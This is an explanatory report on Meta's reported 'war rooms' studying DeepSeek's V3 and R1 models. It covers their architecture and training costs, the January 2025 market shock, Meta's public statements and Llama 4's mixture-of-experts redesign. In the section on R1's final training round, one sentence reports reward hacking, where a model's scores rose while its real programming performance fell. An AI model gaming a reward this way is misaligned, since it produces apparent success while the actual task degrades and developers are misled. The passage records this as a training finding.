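# Meta's "war rooms" on DeepSeek, January 2025: the report, the market shock and what became of Meta's open models

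## What DeepSeek had built by January 2025, and why it was cheap

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer. In less than four weeks around the turn of 2025, it released two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Both came close to the best American models on many tests, and by the company's own figures V3 had cost very little to train. This mattered particularly to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, because its Llama models were the leading Western open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's models were open-weight too. On 26 January 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Meta had formed four "war rooms", temporary teams of engineers, to study them. According to The Decoder, an online magazine that summarised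 the report, Meta's executives worried that the next Llama would not match DeepSeek's models.

*DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, dates V3's release to 26 December 2024, when most of the Western AI world was on holiday. V3 is a general-purpose model like OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1, which followed on 20 January 2025, is a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 does. Confusing the two muddles the question of cost, because most of the computing went into V3. R1 is the product of a much shorter course of further training on top of V3.

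### How V3 saved computation

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, so a bigger model costs proportionally more to train and run. Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, is dense and uses all 405 billion parameters for each token. V3 is larger, at 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them (about 5.5%) for any one token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In most of its layers, many small blocks of parameters, called "experts", replace one large block. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Together the experts can store a great deal, while each token needs only as much computation as it would in a much smaller model.

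The router learns how to divide work among the experts, layer by layer and token by token. Nobody assigns the experts subjects, and the resulting division need not match any subject a person would name. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) simplifies a little when it describes them, as people often do, roughly as specialists in areas such as mathematics or code. The design also doesn't save memory. Whoever runs V3 must keep all 671 billion parameters ready, since the next token may need any of them. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which exceeds the combined 640 gigabytes of eight of the 80-gigabyte chips on which Meta trained Llama.

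Mixtures of experts also tend to become unbalanced during training. Without correction, the router sends more tokens to a few experts, which improve because they get most of the training, so the router picks them even more often. The chips that hold these experts fall behind while the others wait. Engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but the penalty interferes with learning to predict text. DeepSeek relied mainly on adjusting each expert's place in the router's ranking. When an expert receives too many tokens, the training software lowers its ranking a little, and when it receives too few, the software raises it. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight each chosen expert's output gets, so it does little harm to the model's quality.

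Another technique, which DeepSeek named multi-head latent attention, saves more in running the model than in training it. A model produces each token using a record of all the tokens before it, and with long texts this record takes up a lot of the chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs from that. Meta used a simpler method in Llama 3.1 405B, whose 128 attention heads (the components that look back over the text) share eight sets of stored values. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, which helped the model learn more from each passage and later let the company speed up generation by drafting tokens in advance.

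DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for China after the United States banned exports of more powerful ones, according to the news site Parameter. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100 that Meta used but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This is a problem for a mixture-of-experts model such as V3, because the experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel to them and back. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets the chips calculate on one batch of tokens while another is in transit.

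DeepSeek's engineers also did most of the heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers need half the memory and half the data transfer, and the chip multiplies them faster, but they are rounded more coarsely. To keep rounding errors from accumulating, the engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, so that one very large value would not reduce the precision of all the others, and kept the operations more sensitive to rounding at higher precision.

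Little of this was new in outline. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* traces mixtures of experts back to Google's GShard of 2020, and points to a paper that DeepSeek published on the subject in January 2024. DeepSeek had also used its expert design and compressed attention in V3's predecessor, V2. Meta knew about mixtures of experts too, but had decided against using them. Its Llama team wrote in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it chose a dense model "to maximize training stability", and it preferred simple methods elsewhere for similar reasons. That was a defensible choice for a run on up to 16,000 chips, where a failure is expensive. The same paper describes the team's method for extracting code and mathematics from the web as similar to DeepSeek's, which shows that Meta's researchers were reading DeepSeek's work at least half a year before anyone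 reported a war room.

### How R1 learned to reason

A model fresh from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, can continue a passage but does not reliably solve problems. Developers usually then train it on step-by-step solutions written by people. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Daya Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek describe an experiment that skipped this step. They took V3-Base, the pretrained form of V3, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The program compared final answers in mathematics with a reference and ran code against test cases. The model earned one reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning and its answer between separate tags, but none for the quality of the reasoning. The resulting model was R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1.

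The learning rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization, is simple enough to work by hand. The model writes 16 answers to the same question. Each answer gets a reward r, and from it an "advantage":

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four of the sixteen answers are right and earn 1, and the other twelve are wrong and earn 0, ignoring any reward for layout, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so, within limits that keep any single update small. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate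 how well a half-finished answer is going. Comparing answers within the group makes that second model unnecessary. Guo and colleagues found that the older method could come close to theirs after careful tuning, so the newer method mainly saves computing and tuning effort.

The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it began to check and revise its own work. The word "wait" hardly appeared in the early stages and became frequent after about 8,000 of the 10,400 training steps. Guo and colleagues attribute the success of such a simple method to V3-Base's pretraining, which included a great deal of mathematics and code. V3-Base could therefore already produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning had only to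 pick out and strengthen the good ones. If they are right, the method depends on a strong base model, and a company with a weaker one could not expect the same gains from copying it.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through its reasoning. To make R1, the team went back to V3-Base and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The team used the resulting model to generate many solutions, kept the correct ones, and combined about 600,000 of these reasoning samples with 200,000 of other kinds, such as writing and translation. It then trained V3-Base on the combined set and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

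In that last round, a model scored the answers that no program could check, and the team used those scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Longer use had led to reward hacking, in which the scores kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics examination, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, and the two were nearly level in contest programming. But o1 did clearly better in factual recall (47.0% to 30.1% on the SimpleQA test) and on one of two tests of practical software work, so calling R1 its equal overall was generous.

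### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek put the full training of V3 at 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The work would take about 57 days on 2,048 chips. In *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, a note on his blog, the programmer Simon Willison called the training cost by far the most interesting detail in the V3 paper and compared it with that of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's model card for the Llama 3.1 models, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B version.

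| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Mixture of experts | Dense |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Estimated operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip | H800 | H100 |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $5.576 million | $61.68 million |

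The gap in GPU-hours is a factor of 11.1. Most of it needs no secret to explain it. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama, which matches the figure Meta's Llama team published. Llama therefore took 11.5 times as many operations, close to the ratio of GPU-hours. The difference in active parameters (405 billion against 37 billion) accounts for a factor of 10.9, and Llama's training text, which was about 5% larger, accounts for the rest.

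Dividing the operations by the chip time gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each of V3's H800s and about 340 trillion for each of Llama's H100s. These figures are rough, since the formula leaves out part of the work of attention and the GPU-hours may include stages after pretraining, but they give no sign that DeepSeek's chips did more work per second than Meta's. The 8-bit arithmetic and the overlapping schedule seem mainly to have let DeepSeek train a mixture of experts on poorly connected chips without losing the design's theoretical saving.

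V3 was cheaper to train than Llama 3.1 405B and seems to have been about as good. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, DeepSeek reported 75.9% for V3 and Meta reported 73.3% for Llama. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Llama led by 88.6% to 86.1%. Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little. V3 also came out five months after Llama 3.1, in a field where methods improve quickly.

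The $5.576 million is the price of one successful run, and DeepSeek presented it as such. According to *DeepSeek*, a report by the German technology news site Heise, the company stated that the sum excluded earlier research and trial runs of architectures, algorithms and data. The sum also leaves out salaries and uses a hypothetical rent in place of the purchase of a data center. It presumably also excludes the cost of making an earlier model from the R1 series, which DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason in the last stage of its training. Interconnects warned at the time against taking the figure as a guide to what frontier models cost.

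Estimates of the company's total spending are much higher. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, put DeepSeek's spending on servers alone at about $1.6 billion. This outside estimate covers machines used for years and for many models, so it is not the cost of V3 alone. The $5.6 million, in turn, does not cover the cost of running the company. Much of the public argument over whether DeepSeek was "really" cheap compared these two kinds of figures. The comparison with Llama above avoids this problem because both figures measure the chip time of a training run.

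The cost of R1 was not public in January 2025. The first version of the R1 paper had no figures for cost or hardware, according to Heise's *Deepseek-R1*, and DeepSeek supplied them only during peer review at *Nature*, which published the paper in September 2025. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, and creating training samples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate of $2 per GPU-hour. This excludes the cost of training V3-Base, the model R1 was built on. Adding V3's training brings the total to about $5.87 million, which still excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model with older A100 chips.

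Some news reports, including Parameter's, compared the $294,000 with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training his company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. The comparison is lopsided because the $294,000 covers only the last and cheapest stage of DeepSeek's training, while Altman's figure covers all of OpenAI's.

According to The Decoder, DeepSeek charged between 17 and 27 times less than OpenAI for comparable services. A model with 37 billion active parameters and a compressed attention record is cheap to run, which must account for part of the difference. It is hard to tell from the prices how large a part, because they also depend on the margin each company wants or the loss it will accept to win customers.

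### How R1 relates to Llama, and what was already in print

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a model it had trained itself, not from Meta's Llama. After finishing R1, DeepSeek trained six smaller models by other companies on the 800,000 samples it had gathered for R1, so that they would pick up its way of reasoning. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Four of the six were Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek released the results under names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

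Meta's licence lets people modify Llama 3.1 and distribute the result under certain conditions. The name of any such model must begin with "Llama", which DeepSeek's does not, and a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out must ask Meta for permission. DeepSeek released R1 itself under the MIT License, which has no comparable restrictions. Meta's engineers could therefore download and examine R1, and they could also study how training on its outputs had changed two of Meta's own models.

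The V3 paper described the expert design, the balancing method, the compressed attention, the 8-bit arithmetic and the communication schedule, and the R1 paper explained how to reward a model for checkable answers. Together they explained most of how DeepSeek had trained and run its models so cheaply, and both were published before Meta set up its war rooms. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, told Science News that the company "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*). Even so, it takes months to rebuild a training system around a new architecture, and reading about a method does not give a team the experience of the people who made it work.

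One of Meta's four teams reportedly had the task of finding out what data DeepSeek had used for training. DeepSeek described V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens as high-quality and diverse, but Willison remarked that they were "not otherwise documented". Meta had disclosed more about Llama 3's training data, which was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. It had also published several pages on how it filtered web data.

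In the later version of the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues wrote that V3-Base was trained on web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, and that DeepSeek had not deliberately included text generated by other models. They added that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have acquired some of those models' knowledge indirectly. They did not list the sources or their proportions, so outsiders cannot check this account or tell how much of V3's quality came from its data.

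## The report of four war rooms and the week of 27 January 2025

### A leak and a budget

A few days before The Information's report, an anonymous author wrote about "panic" in Meta's generative AI group, which builds Llama, on Blind, a site where employees of technology companies discuss their employers. On Thursday 23 January, a forum user copied part of the post to a political message board (usonian, 2025, *Meta genai org in panic mode*).

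According to the summary in The Decoder's *Deepseek puts pressure on Meta with open source AI models*, the author claimed that V3 had already beaten the unreleased Llama 4 on benchmarks and that R1 had made matters worse. Engineers were working frantically to analyse and adopt DeepSeek's technology. The author also complained that a group meant to be small and technical had grown too large as employees rushed to join it, and that a single department head earned more than V3's entire training budget.

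Blind verifies where its users work, so the author was probably a Meta employee, but may not have worked on Llama or seen its test scores. The complaint about pay is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares a person's salary with the rental price of one training run.

On Friday 24 January Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would spend up to $65 billion in 2025. According to Reuters' *Meta to spend up to $65 billion this year* (2025), the money was for a data center of more than two gigawatts, about one gigawatt of new computing power within the year, and enough graphics processors to bring Meta's total to more than 1.3 million by the end of 2025. The Decoder suspected that Zuckerberg was answering the rumours indirectly. That may explain the timing of the post, but it hardly explains the budget, which must have taken much longer than a week to plan.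 Reuters described the plan as aimed at OpenAI and Google. Only days before, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project.

Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said the following week that most of the $65 billion in capital expenditure would go to the core business, meaning the apps and the advertising that pays for them. Much of that spending is also on AI, but for ranking posts and selecting ads rather than for Llama.

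### What The Information reported, and on whose word

The scoop appeared on Sunday 26 January. Slashdot's *Meta Sets Up War Rooms To Analyze DeepSeek's Tech* names the reporters as Kalley Huang and Stephanie Palazzolo. Their article is behind a paywall, so this account relies on two summaries, one by The Decoder and a fuller one in Fortune, *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

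Meta had reportedly formed four teams. Two were to work out how High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, had lowered the cost of training and running its models, so that Meta could use the same tactics for Llama. The third was to find out what data DeepSeek had trained on, and the fourth was to consider how Meta might restructure the Llama models to be more like DeepSeek's.

These questions were sensible, though some were harder than others. A Slashdot commenter mocked the effort because DeepSeek had "literally released an open paper" on its methods, but that paper was little help to the data team.

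The report's sourcing is thin. Its account of the four teams and their tasks comes from one anonymous Meta employee. Two employees with direct knowledge of Meta's efforts to catch up said that Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had told colleagues he was worried that DeepSeek's newest model could outperform even the next Llama. This is a secondhand account of Oldham's concern about what might happen, and his job was to run the computers, not to train the model. The summaries don't rule out that one of these employees wrote the Blind post or had read it, so the report and the post may not be independent evidence.

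Meta did not deny the account in its statement to The Information. Its spokesman Jon Carvill said that evaluating rival models was standard practice. Meta also said in the statement that it had done so since forming its generative AI group, and promised that Llama 4 would extend its lead in open models. All of this could be true whether or not the four teams existed. Earlier reactions to V3 give some support to the claim that such evaluation was routine. The Information had noted on 30 December that senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta reacted to V3 almost immediately, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, called the model "excellent" around the same time. The later report added that this ordinary interest had become an organised effort driven by worry.

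Retellings soon added to the report. Tangermann, in *Zuckerberg Convening Huge "War Rooms"*, put Zuckerberg in charge and called the rooms "huge", and Windows Central wrote that Zuckerberg had assembled them. Neither summary of the original says who gave the order or how many engineers took part. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that "Mark Zuckerberg's Meta" had assembled the teams, and a hurried rewrite could easily have dropped the word "Meta". The report as summarised doesn't support the claim that Zuckerberg gave the order, though he may well have. Tangermann also placed the spending announcement "over the weekend", which makes it look like part of the same response, but it came two days before the report.

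Tangermann also wrote that the war rooms wanted to combine several AI models into one, "much like DeepSeek". This is probably a misunderstanding of V3, which is a single model that uses a mixture of experts.

### Monday's market

On Monday 27 January, investors sold almost all stocks connected with building AI data centers. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, fell 17%. It lost $589 billion in market value according to Semafor's *US tech stocks tumble following launch of China’s DeepSeek* (2025), or $593 billion according to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025). Either figure was the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* put the previous record at $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024.

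| Company | Main connection with AI | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation Energy | Electricity for data centers | −20.8% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17% |
| Oracle | Data centers | −14% |
| Alphabet | Models and cloud computing | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, partner of OpenAI | −2.1% |
| Meta | Models, and AI in its own apps | +1.9% |
| Apple | Little spending on AI so far | +3.3% |

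The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 3.1% and the S&P 500 lost 1.5%. But Choe (2025), in *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut*, reported for the Associated Press that most American stocks rose that day. The losses were concentrated in one industry and its suppliers.

News reports often gave the wider loss as $1 trillion, but they counted different groups of shares. Before trading opened in New York, Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg estimate that the Nasdaq 100 and an index of European technology shares were together on course to lose that much. Semafor used the figure for the whole American stock market. Reuters reported a loss of more than $1 trillion for chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI.

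Meta's shares closed up 1.9%, according to *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025), written for the research firm Morningstar. Semafor nevertheless listed Meta among the companies that were "down sharply", and *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) also had it falling, perhaps because the shares had been lower earlier in the day. The mistake matters because it makes Meta look like a victim of the crash. Investors seem instead to have reasoned that, because Meta buys chips and gives its models away, a cheaper way to build and run models would lower its costs without taking away a product it sells.

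All the technical news predated Monday. V3 and its price had been public for a month, and R1 for a week. Public attention grew over the weekend, when DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store and people who had never read a machine learning paper heard of the $6 million model.

Nvidia's share price had risen from under $20 to over $140 in less than two years because investors expected a handful of very large companies to keep buying more chips every year. Sellers reasoned that if a strong model needed far fewer chips than expected, those companies might buy fewer. Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée told Bloomberg that DeepSeek could "derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain", because so few customers paid for all of it. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor described the same fear of "peak spending" on graphics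 processors.

Cantor's analysts thought the fear was wrong, and most of Wall Street's published comment agreed with them. Their argument is an old one. In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied this "Jevons paradox" to AI that week. For chips it comes down to a product:

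chips needed = number of tasks × chip time per task

Suppose new methods cut the chip time per task to a tenth. Demand for chips then halves if people use AI five times as much, and doubles if they use it twenty times as much. The paradox therefore holds only if use responds strongly enough to price, and nobody could measure that response in January 2025. Several of those who invoked the paradox also had a commercial interest in higher demand. Cantor was recommending Nvidia's shares, and Microsoft rents out computing power.

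Brian Colello of Morningstar argued more modestly that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, so buyers would probably take all they could get even if each model needed fewer. This argument didn't depend on a forecast of how people would use AI. It gave reason to expect little change in the near term but left the longer term open.

### What Zuckerberg said on the record

Meta reported its results on Wednesday 29 January. The transcript of its *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025) is the best evidence of the company's position that week, because the chief executive spoke under his own name and with legal duties to investors, though he also had a strong reason to reassure them. Nobody on the call mentioned war rooms, so the transcript neither confirms nor refutes the report.

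Zuckerberg's answer to Douglas Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, confirms the purpose that The Information had described. Anmuth asked what it would mean for Meta if DeepSeek and others could train faster and more cheaply. Zuckerberg said that DeepSeek had done "a number of novel things" that Meta was "still digesting", and that Meta hoped to implement some of the advances in its own systems. He called this normal and said that every new competitor with an advance teaches the rest of the field something, whether it is Chinese or not.

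Zuckerberg was more cautious about spending than some summaries suggest. He said it was "probably too early" to have a strong opinion about what DeepSeek meant for infrastructure. He conceded that Meta might one day learn that heavy investment gave it no advantage, but said that for now he would bet that it did. Li kept the 2025 capital spending forecast at $60–65 billion.

Zuckerberg gave two reasons. Reasoning models get better answers by computing for longer on each question, so computing was already shifting from training models to running them. Meta also serves billions of people, which is expensive even if the model was cheap to train.

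Some arithmetic supports him. The 1.3 million processors that Meta planned to own by the end of 2025 could supply the 30.84 million GPU-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B in about 24 hours, and those used to train V3 in a little over two. In practice, no company could run all its processors on one model, the processors are of different kinds, and research takes many runs besides the final one. Still, the cost of training a single Llama clearly did not determine the size of the budget, so a cheaper way to train one gave Meta little reason to cut it.

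Lower running costs mattered to Meta because its assistant had more than 700 million monthly users. By Zuckerberg's account of where the computing was going, DeepSeek's savings in running a model were worth more to Meta than its savings in training one. He did not say what Meta would do with the savings. His confidence that the budget should stay the same depended on an unstated assumption that Meta would find uses for whatever capacity it saved, as in the Jevons argument.

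He also said that Llama 4 was "making great progress in training", that a small version had finished pretraining, and that Meta now aimed to lead the field, whereas with Llama 3 it had aimed only to compete with closed models. This is hard to reconcile with Oldham's reported warning, though Meta could have hoped to lead even if one of its directors doubted that it would.

### Panic or vindication

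On the same day as the call, Cade Metz and Mike Isaac of The New York Times (2025) described a very different mood at Meta, whose engineers felt vindicated. According to a summary of their article by TheFly, a financial news service, Meta had given away technology that cost it millions to build, DeepSeek had used it along with other free tools, and Meta's executives took the result as evidence that upstarts could now compete with the giants. Since DeepSeek did not build its main models on Llama's parameters, "used" here can refer only to published ideas and tools.

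LeCun had said much the same in public a few days earlier on Threads, Meta's social network. He argued that people who saw China overtaking the United States were misreading the news, and that open models were overtaking closed ones. He said DeepSeek had benefited from open research, added its own ideas and published them, so that others could now benefit too.

This is a good account of how DeepSeek's work reached Meta, but it does not help Llama much, because Meta wanted developers to build on its own models, not just on any open model. Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (2025) pointed out that Meta had spent two years presenting Llama as the open alternative to OpenAI, but DeepSeek had turned out to be the real disrupter. The Japan Times (2025) also described a threat to the political part of Zuckerberg's case. He had long argued that an American open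 model would help keep the United States ahead of China, but developers now had a free Chinese model that was at least as good.

On the call, Zuckerberg said there was going to be a global open-source standard and "it's important that it's an American standard". He said the recent news had only strengthened his conviction. Yet according to The Information, Meta was then considering whether to use DeepSeek's model in its own advertising products. If so, Meta was unsure that Llama was the best choice for its own use, even though it wanted the world to standardise on it.

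A person could believe that Meta had been right to publish its models and also fear that the next one would be second-best. An unnamed Meta employee told the Financial Times, in a remark Tangermann repeats, that the main frustration was "Why didn't we come up with this first?" That sounds more like wounded pride than panic. The only evidence of real panic is the Blind post. The evidence of serious concern is better, because The Information's sources and the Financial Times's employee all describe it, but all of them are anonymous. The case for vindication comes largely from executives and from LeCun, who had defended open release for years and staked his reputation on it.

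### Had the chip controls failed?

Outside Meta, the sharpest political argument of the week was about American export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had barred the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China to hold back Chinese AI. Many people saw DeepSeek as proof that the policy had failed, or had even backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become efficient. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

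Others doubted that DeepSeek had made do with so little. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, told CNBC that his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had 50,000 of the banned H100 chips and could not admit it. He offered no evidence. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, also expected scepticism about which chips the company had used. If Wang was right, the export controls had still failed, but because smugglers got round them rather than because DeepSeek didn't need the chips.

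Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected both versions in an essay published that week, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. By his estimate, better methods were already cutting the cost of a given level of AI ability about fourfold every year. V3 came out well after the American models it resembled and was, in his view, somewhat weaker, so a training cost about eight times lower than theirs would have been "totally normal". He argued that DeepSeek's costs fit a known trend, and that the surprise was that a Chinese company had been the first to reach the expected lower cost.

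He then argued, much as the chip analysts did, that companies spend such savings on better models because greater intelligence is so valuable. Amodei expected AI that was better than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. A few thousand chips, or even 50,000, would not be enough. If China could get millions, both it and the United States would have such systems. Otherwise, the United States and its allies might have them alone, at least for a while, and could perhaps turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He concluded that efficiency gains made the controls more important, because each chip would do more.

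Amodei repeated the reported figure of 50,000 chips but said they were from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and two weaker chips for the Chinese market, the H800 and the H20. He thought DeepSeek probably had a mix of chips that were still legal, chips shipped before a ban and some smuggled chips. To him this showed that the export controls were working, though imperfectly, because without them DeepSeek would have had only H100s.

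Amodei had an obvious interest, because Anthropic sells closed models that compete with DeepSeek's, and his argument depends on a forecast that V3 could not test. But the case that the controls had failed had a more obvious weakness, because the United States did not ban the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek said it trained V3, until October 2023. V3 is therefore evidence that the first version of the rules left a large gap, but poor evidence about the later version, whose effects would appear only as Chinese companies needed to replace and enlarge their chip stocks.

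Efficiency alone also seems unlikely to cancel an advantage in chips, because DeepSeek published its methods. A company with more chips could apply them on a larger scale, as Zuckerberg had just told investors Meta hoped to do.

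## Llama 4 and what it took from DeepSeek, February to June 2025

On Friday 4 April 2025, The Information reported that Meta had delayed the release of Llama 4 at least twice and might do so again. Two people familiar with the matter said the model had fallen short of Meta's hopes on technical tests, particularly in reasoning and mathematics. Meta also worried that it was worse than OpenAI's models at spoken conversation. According to a Reuters summary of the report by Priyanka.G, *Meta nears release of new AI model Llama 4 this month*, Llama 4 was expected to borrow from DeepSeek, with at least one version built as a mixture of experts.

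The Decoder's fuller summary, *Meta reportedly prepares to launch Llama 4 after delays and internal overhaul*, connects this choice to the war rooms. Meta's staff had argued about mixtures of experts for more than a year, and DeepSeek's success with the design was reportedly a turning point. Meta released the first Llama 4 models the next day, so outsiders could compare them with V3.

### Scout, Maverick and Behemoth

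In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta announced two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. The table combines Meta's figures with those in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The token counts and GPU-hours for Scout and Maverick are from Meta's model cards, as reported in an independent digest also titled *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026).

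| | Scout | Maverick | Behemoth | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion | 288 billion | 37 billion |
| Experts to choose from | 16 | 128 | 16 | 256 |
| Experts used per token | 1, plus 1 shared | 1, plus 1 shared | Not disclosed | 8, plus 1 shared |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit weights | 16-bit and 8-bit weights | 8-bit training | Mostly 8-bit training |
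| Training tokens | 40 trillion | 22 trillion | Over 30 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| GPU-hours | 5.0 million | 2.38 million | Not disclosed | 2.788 million |
| Longest input, in tokens | 10 million | 1 million | Not disclosed | 128,000 |

Maverick took fewer GPU-hours to train than V3. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, its training would have cost about $4.8 million, so Meta could have advertised a similarly low cost. But that figure excludes the cost of Behemoth, whose outputs Meta used to help train Maverick. Meta said that it pretrained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs, each running at 390 trillion operations per second. If Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion tokens, the usual estimate (6 × active parameters × tokens) gives 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 37 million GPU-hours, more than Llama 3.1 405B took.

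### What Meta took and what it left

All earlier Llamas were dense, so switching to a mixture-of-experts design was a large change for Meta. The idea was not distinctively Chinese, though. Besides Google's early work, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* points to Mixtral, a language model of this type from the French company Mistral that was in use by January 2024.

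Llama 4 most closely matches V3 in its use of a shared expert. Every token passes through this expert, whatever else the router picks, so it can learn what most tokens need and leave the other experts free to specialize. DeepSeek's engineers say their design differs from older ones, such as Google's GShard, in having shared experts and a larger number of smaller experts. Meta adopted the shared expert but apparently did not switch to more numerous, smaller experts.

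With one routed expert per token and dense layers between its expert layers, Maverick resembles Google's designs of 2020 and 2021 more than it resembles V3. In *Llama 4*, a technical review, Wolfe argues that Maverick's experts must be smaller than Scout's, because Maverick has 16 times as many experts but only four times the parameters. But Maverick has 128 experts to Scout's 16, which is eight times as many, and has them only in every other layer. If Scout has experts in every layer, experts of equal size would give Maverick about four times Scout's parameters, which is what Meta reports.

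Meta also used 8-bit training for Behemoth, as DeepSeek had for V3. Researchers had studied the method for years, but DeepSeek described V3 as the first proof that it worked on an extremely large model. Meta seems to have gained little speed from it. Behemoth's training ran at 390 trillion operations per second per chip, within the range of 380 to 430 trillion that Meta had reported for pretraining Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit numbers.

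In its announcement, Meta did not mention two other parts of V3, compressed attention and the prediction of several tokens at once. Wolfe notes that Meta also did not disclose how it kept the experts' workloads balanced. Meta focused instead on very long inputs and on training with images and text together, whereas V3 handles only text.

### Could the redesign have begun in January?

The best-known account of the decision comes from CNBC's *Meta's AI spending spree is Wall Street's focus in second-quarter earnings* (2025), published on 29 July. The commentator M.G. Siegler, in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, quotes the relevant passages. Unnamed people told CNBC that R1's sudden popularity in January had caught Meta off guard and led it to re-evaluate Llama's architecture. Some staff wanted Llama 4 to stay dense, as Meta had originally planned, partly because that version was to support better voice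 recognition. The other side won, in part because of DeepSeek's innovations and in part because executives saw a chance to overtake OpenAI. (Siegler adds that DeepSeek had largely distilled R1 from Llama, which is the wrong way round.)

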